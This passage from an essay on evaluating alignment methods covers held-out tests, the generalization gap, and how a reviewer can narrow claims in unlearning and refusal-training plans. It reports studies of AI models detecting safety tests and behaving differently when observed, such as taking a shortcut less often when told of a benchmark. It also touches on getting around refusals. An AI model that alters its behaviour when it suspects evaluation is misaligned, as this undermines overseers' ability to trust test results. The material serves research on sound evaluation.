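The main experiments also tested general ability, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 grade-school math problems, and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to count as a failure.

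Smaller losses could therefore pass the check, and apparently they did. The score for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but no drop was large enough to fail. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. That estimate is rough because some of the ten runs share an untrained model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

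### The generalization gap

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, summarise the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data in a single number, the generalization gap:

Δ_gen = WTR_ID − WTR_OOD

WTR is the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which a judge model rates the tested model's answer at least as good as a reference answer. ID stands for in-distribution data and OOD for out-of-distribution data. A gap near zero means the method does about equally well on both.

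The study compared several ways of training LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on human preferences. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning guided by a separate reward model. DPO and ORPO learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and KTO needs only a label marking each answer as good or bad. All four methods used the same safety data from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table shows how often each model answered a harmful request that it should have refused.

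| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on familiar data, but on DataAdvisor, KTO's model answered more than a third of the harmful requests and PPO's answered almost none. An in-distribution test would have ranked these methods wrongly for anyone concerned with requests like DataAdvisor's.

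The gap is easy to misread without the two scores behind it, because a method that is equally bad on familiar and unfamiliar data has a gap of zero. PPO's gap in overall safety on DataAdvisor was −4.6 percentage points, which means it did better on the unfamiliar data. The gap also depends on the difficulty of the data and the quality of the reference answers. The references for the two unfamiliar safety datasets came from a different source, a larger model whose answers people then corrected. The closed fraction avoids some of these problems by comparing a model's scores on the same data before and after training. A researcher could report it for familiar and unfamiliar data side by side.

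Janiak and colleagues are also unsure how unfamiliar their data is. Safety training sets are meant to cover every kind of harmful request, so it is hard to find a safety dataset that is clearly outside them. For example, PPO and DPO both did worse on BeaverTails than on DataAdvisor, even though some of the same people created BeaverTails and the familiar training set. A researcher who chose the held-out dataset by how unrelated its origin seemed would have picked DataAdvisor, the easier test for these two methods.

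### What a good held-out test leaves unknown

Even with well-chosen test data, researchers often can't tell whether a language model was trained on it, because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for tests where researchers assume without checking that the test data is new. For example, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B, released in 2026, on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that could have been in the model's pretraining data.

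Comparing the model before and after safety training reduces this problem, since both versions had the same pretraining. However, safety training might still work better on material that was in the pretraining data. Scenarios invented during an audit are less likely to have been in that data, although they may still closely resemble published ones.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. If they look at the score and then change their method, they start to fit the method to that test, even if they never train on it. A whole field can do this over several years by keeping and publishing whatever scores well on a standard benchmark. Hupkes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gorman and Bedrick, which found that language-processing models scored much lower on new random splits than in published results on the standard split. The new splits were also in-distribution,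 so the drop suggests that the published scores partly reflected the choice of split.

Publishing a held-out test can also make it unsuitable for later experiments. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did not know which benchmarks were held out, but they could search the web and read papers. The paper now lists those benchmarks, so anyone who repeats the experiment and gives the agents web access would need to choose new ones.

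Another problem is what researchers call evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often do this and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site The Decoder. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

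In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

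Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. So a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can affect its behaviour, although some of the original gap could also exist because the evaluations were harder than the real situations.

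In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the OpenAI study, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

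Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this in their runs on larger models by rejecting methods that increased signs of evaluation awareness. Their judge rated how clearly a model showed that it recognised a test, and gave the highest rating to models that said so unprompted. But a model that noticed the test and gave no sign of it would have passed this check.

A more direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. The comparison requires records of what models do for actual users, which outside researchers usually can't get.

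## How can a reviewer find and repair the flaw before the experiment is run?

A mentor who spots a mismatch between the test and the claim in a written plan can fix it with little work, often by adding a few test conditions or rewording the claim.

### A procedure for reading a plan

1. Underline the words that set the scope of the claim, such as "removes", "robust" or "safe".
2. List how the intended use differs from the training data, including source, wording, format, setting and whether anyone will be trying to cause a failure.
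3. Write down a rival explanation, meaning something other than the claim that would also produce a good result on the planned test.
4. Find the cheapest condition in which the claim and the rival explanation predict different results.
5. Write into the plan what result in that condition would count against the claim.
6. Add the condition to the experiment, or narrow the claim until the planned test supports it.

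*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist of 32 items, gives scientists who use machine learning a similar starting point. Researchers using it first name the population or distribution that their claim is about. Later, they justify why the test data represents it and say where they do not expect the findings to hold.

A reviewer can distinguish claims about a trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. A researcher can test "this model refuses harmful requests" on one model, but testing "this training makes models refuse harmful requests" requires several training runs and more than one starting model.

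The table gives some common scope words, with narrower claims that an in-distribution test could support.

| Word | What the researcher is claiming | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Removes | The weights no longer contain the information | Lowers accuracy on these questions |
| Generalizes | The method works on sources, formats or settings absent from training | Works on new examples from the same sources |
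| Robust | The method withstands an attacker with a stated budget | Withstands new examples of the attacks used in training |
| Safe | The model avoids serious harm wherever people will use it | Refuses most requests of this kind in chat |

Deeb and Roger recommend that unlearning researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access.

Listing the differences often reveals a step that nobody has examined. For example, developers may train a model on answers that people can check, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to answers that people can't check. Some alignment researchers advise developers to avoid such steps, test them, or argue that they are smaller than those in competing proposals. But a reviewer can't demand a test for every difference, because every useful system has to generalize somehow. The reviewer can shorten the list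 by naming a rival explanation and keeping only the differences that could expose it.

Good experiments distinguish between hypotheses, according to *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, an essay by a researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers. Bayes' rule gives a way to check whether a planned test does this:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

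To use invented numbers, suppose a reviewer thinks an unlearning method is equally likely to remove knowledge or only hide it. A low benchmark score has a 95% chance of occurring if the knowledge is gone and a 90% chance if it is hidden, so a low score should raise the reviewer's confidence in removal from 50% to only 51%. If hidden knowledge would produce a low score on some other test only 10% of the time, and removed knowledge still 95% of the time, a low score there would raise that confidence from 50% to 90%. Adding more questions of the original kind doesn't help, because a low score would still be likely under both explanations.

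A researcher can't fix the plan by writing that there is "suggestive evidence" of removal, because a result that both explanations predict about equally well is hardly evidence. Narrowing the claim works because it changes what the result has to support. The narrowest kind of claim in the essay is an existence proof, such as "an unlearned model can still contain the knowledge", which needs just one trustworthy example.

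Researchers should decide what would count against the claim before they see the results, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The essay treats a prediction confirmed by a pre-specified experiment as stronger evidence than an interpretation made later. For claims about attackers, the decision has to include a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, claims about defences are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

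Carlini and colleagues also provide a checklist for testing defences, but they warn readers not to follow it blindly. They expect some useless defences would satisfy every item and note that some of the strongest do not. The six steps above have the same limits because they depend on the reviewer thinking of the right rival explanation.

### An unlearning plan

Suppose the researcher in the invented unlearning plan described earlier is testing a new method. The researcher will write that it "removes hazardous knowledge" if the model then scores low on WMDP's biology questions and its MMLU score changes little.

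A reviewer might comment, "'Removes' is a claim about the weights, but both tests measure only answers. A model that had learned to scramble its answers on this subject would get the same scores. Retraining on some of the facts should bring back the others if they are still in the weights, but not if they are gone. Please add that test, or write 'lowers accuracy on WMDP' instead."

To add it, she can use Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on one set of facts, T, and measures its accuracy on another, V. She first drops questions that share a fact with another question, test a skill, or can be answered from the options alone. She then randomly divides 785 of the remaining questions into five sets of 157, using four as T and one as V. A language model rewrites all the facts as plain sentences for unlearning, while retraining and testing use multiple-choice questions.

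For comparison, she uses O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary model and its counterpart trained on filtered data. She applies unlearning to copies of the ordinary model and retrains four models in the same way:

| Model | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no unlearning | Shows how well a model that has the knowledge does after retraining |
| Filtered model | Shows how well a model does after retraining if it had little of the knowledge to begin with |
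| Ordinary model after RMU | Checks that the retraining can bring back hidden knowledge |
| Ordinary model after the new method | Tests the claim |

The RMU model is included because an attack that fails may simply have been too weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences already known to be broken. If retraining recovers little from the RMU model, a low score for the new method would not be evidence of removal.

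She takes her retraining budget from Deeb and Roger, who made six passes through T with each of six settings for the size of the weight updates. They measured accuracy on V after every pass and kept the best result. If her method is designed to resist retraining, she should search more widely, as they did when they tested a model protected by RepNoise.

Every model has to get the same search, because picking the best of 36 scores makes even a guessing model look better than it is. Guessing on 157 four-choice questions averages 25%, but the best of 36 independent scores would average about 32%. Deeb and Roger's control model, which had never seen the invented birthdays, reached 31.2% at best, so most or all of its apparent gain could have come from picking the best score.

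The number of questions limits what she can conclude. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error on 157 questions is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 157) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points. Her claim depends on the difference between two models, which has a standard error of about 5.6 points if their errors are independent. Even if the two models scored the same, the true gap could be as large as about 11 points. She therefore runs the test five times, using each set as V once. With all 785 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points and the margin of error about 5.

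Before running anything, she decides that she can't say her method "removes" the knowledge if the true gap between her unlearned model and the filtered model is more than 10 points after retraining. An observed gap below 5 points supports the claim, one above 15 counts against it, and anything in between leaves the question open. The 10-point limit is a judgement about how much remaining knowledge is acceptable, and a stricter limit would require more test questions. If her method fails but her model recovers much less knowledge than one unlearned with RMU, she can still claim that her method resists this retraining better than RMU.

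The added computation consists of 120 retraining runs (four models, five choices of V and six update sizes), each with six passes through 628 short questions. On two graphics processors, at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack and with about 100 tokens per question, the runs would take about three hours, or perhaps a day with loading and testing. Preparing the questions would probably take longer, perhaps a week of her time. If she can't spare that, she can make the narrower claim about WMDP accuracy, which requires no new experiment.

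### A refusal-training plan

In the hypothetical refusal plan described earlier, a researcher trains a model to refuse 4,000 harmful requests and tests it on 1,000 others. Suppose the researcher plans to write that the model is "safe to release as an assistant" if it refuses nearly all of the 1,000. People will use the assistant in chat and as an agent with access to email and files.

A reviewer might comment: "The word 'safe' covers reworded requests, work as an agent and users who try to get around the refusals. But all 1,000 test requests come from the same collection as the training data, and the model receives them all in chat. A model would pass this test if it had learned to give a stock refusal to requests phrased like these, or if it refused everything."

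The revised plan adds four conditions. For the first two, the researcher sets a limit of 5% on the share of harmful requests the model may comply with. The costs are rough estimates for someone who already has the trained model.

| Condition | Size | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out family of wording | 200 requests, each reworded once | 4 or fewer unsafe answers | 16 or more | One day |
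| Agent setting | 60 simulated office tasks | No harmful actions | 7 or more | One to two weeks |
| Adaptive tester | 50 requests, up to 20 attempts each | Tester succeeds on 5 or fewer | 6 or more | Three days |
| Harmless requests | 300 borderline but acceptable requests | Wrong refusals rise by less than 2 points | Rise of more than 8 points | Half a day |

The limits in the first two rows allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 5%, each result listed there would occur less than 5% of the time. If a result falls between the limits, the researcher would need more requests or tasks to settle the claim.

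The held-out wording tests whether the model has only learned to recognise familiar phrasing. Most rewordings barely affect refusals, so the researcher should choose a type that has defeated refusal training in other models, such as phrasing requests as questions about the past. The researcher should also run the test on the version of the model from before refusal training, because if that version gives few unsafe answers, the test can't show much improvement.

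In the agent setting, the rival explanation is that the model's habit of refusing is limited to chat. Each task includes a harmful request as part of ordinary office work. The researcher counts what the model does with its tools, since the model could object in words and still complete the task. This condition takes the most work because someone has to build the simulated office, although an existing benchmark could reduce that work.

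The adaptive tester is a colleague who knows how the training worked but did not help develop it. The tester has two days, can only send messages to the model, and records every attempt. Carlini and colleagues point out that many nearly identical attacks add little, so the attempts should differ in kind.

If the tester instead succeeded by changing the model's weights, the result would be useful but would not refute this claim. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to published defences, saying that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defenders' stated threat model.

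This takes less work for the original team than for others. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who broke most of the nine published image defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

The harmless requests help catch a model that passes the other tests by refusing too much. Carlini and colleagues similarly ask for a defence's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, because a defence that badly reduces ordinary performance may not be worth using. The limits in the table assume that the model wrongly refused about 3% of these requests before training and that the researcher will accept a rise of at most 5 percentage points.

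The researcher should run the quickest conditions first. If the model fails on wording held out from training, he has lost a day and can fix the training before anyone builds an office simulation. If he has only two days, he can test the held-out wording and the harmless requests, then limit the claim to refusals in chat when there is no determined attacker.

If the model passes all four, he could replace "safe to release" with: "The model complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests in one unfamiliar style of wording and in a set of simulated office tasks. A tester with two days and no access to the weights got around its refusals on at most 5 of 50 requests." This would not cover every use of the assistant, but someone deciding whether to release the model could see what the tests covered.

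### When an in-distribution test is enough

An in-distribution test is the right first check that training worked. Running it first can also save time, because a team can skip the harder tests if the method fails. Suppose the in-distribution test takes one day, the harder tests take 20, and 30% of methods pass the in-distribution test. Running it first takes an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 days per method, compared with 21 days for running every test on every method.

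A negative result on familiar data seldom needs a harder test. If a model still complies with the requests it was trained to refuse, there is little reason to test it on unusual ones. But the result may reflect one attempt more than the method in general. The essay on writing papers warns that projects can fail through incompetence or bad luck, so a researcher claiming that a method doesn't work has to show that they implemented it well.

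Testing on familiar data can also be enough when the claim is limited to a fixed stream of data. Kapoor and colleagues describe companies that use machine learning to predict which advertisements people will click. The patterns only have to hold within the company, which can often easily check whether its predictions came true. Such a test could also be enough for a detector that sorts one company's support messages.

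A familiar test is enough only while incoming messages resemble the ones in the test. Kapoor and colleagues list changes in technology, population and behaviour as reasons a model may get worse over time. A team that relies on a familiar test should therefore keep labelling a sample of new messages and stop relying on the old score if accuracy on them drops. If people start writing messages to evade the detector, the team needs an adversarial test.

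Kapoor and colleagues note that unrepresentative data can be suitable for comparisons within a sample, even if it can't support conclusions about a wider population. A researcher can use a random split to test whether one training method beats another on a particular set of requests, as long as the claim is only about requests like those.

### Would ordinary peer review catch it?

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives both researchers and reviewers instructions that cover this flaw. It requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one. Under the 2026 checklist, researchers' claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize to other settings, and researchers should consider the scope of their claims, for example if they tested a method on only a few datasets. NeurIPS also asks reviewers whether experiments or theory support the claims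 well.

Researchers fill in the checklist themselves, so someone who hasn't noticed the mismatch can honestly answer that the claims are accurate. A "no" answer is generally not grounds for rejection, although NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view one unfavourably on the question about claims. Reviewers also see the checklist only after the researchers have run the experiments and written the paper, when narrowing the claim is easier than adding a test. NeurIPS makes narrowing less risky by telling reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

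*REFORMS* has more specific questions about scope, and Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be useful from the planning stage onwards. However, they wrote it for studies that use machine learning to answer scientific questions. They exclude research on machine learning methods, a category that would include most papers proposing a new unlearning or refusal method, though they say parts of the checklist could still help there. They also point out that an earlier checklist for methods research had no question about which distribution the claims covered, because such research often aims to improve performance on a benchmark.

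Tests on familiar data are common in machine learning. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) examined 195 papers on language processing and computer vision and found that 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, while 53 used data from a different one. Some did both, so between 122 and 142 papers, or roughly two-thirds, had only an in-distribution test. The number with the flaw may be lower, because some of those papers may have made only narrow claims, which such a test can support.

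One possible reason for the imbalance is that researchers have paid much less attention to evaluating out-of-distribution generalization than to developing methods for it, as Yu, Liu and colleagues found in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). Hupkes and colleagues also concluded in 2022 that extensive generalization testing was not standard in language processing, and that papers disagreed about what it should involve.

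There is also some evidence that peer review misses unsuitable tests. The nine image defences that researchers re-examined in 2018 had all passed review at ICLR, another leading conference, but most failed the re-examination. Carlini and colleagues wrote a year later that most papers proposing such defences were quickly shown to be wrong. Peer review also misses leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found 329 affected papers and describe that count as a lower bound.

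None of these counts covers alignment papers specifically. They also can't show how often reviewers catch the flaw, because they leave out papers that reviewers rejected and claims that researchers narrowed before publication.
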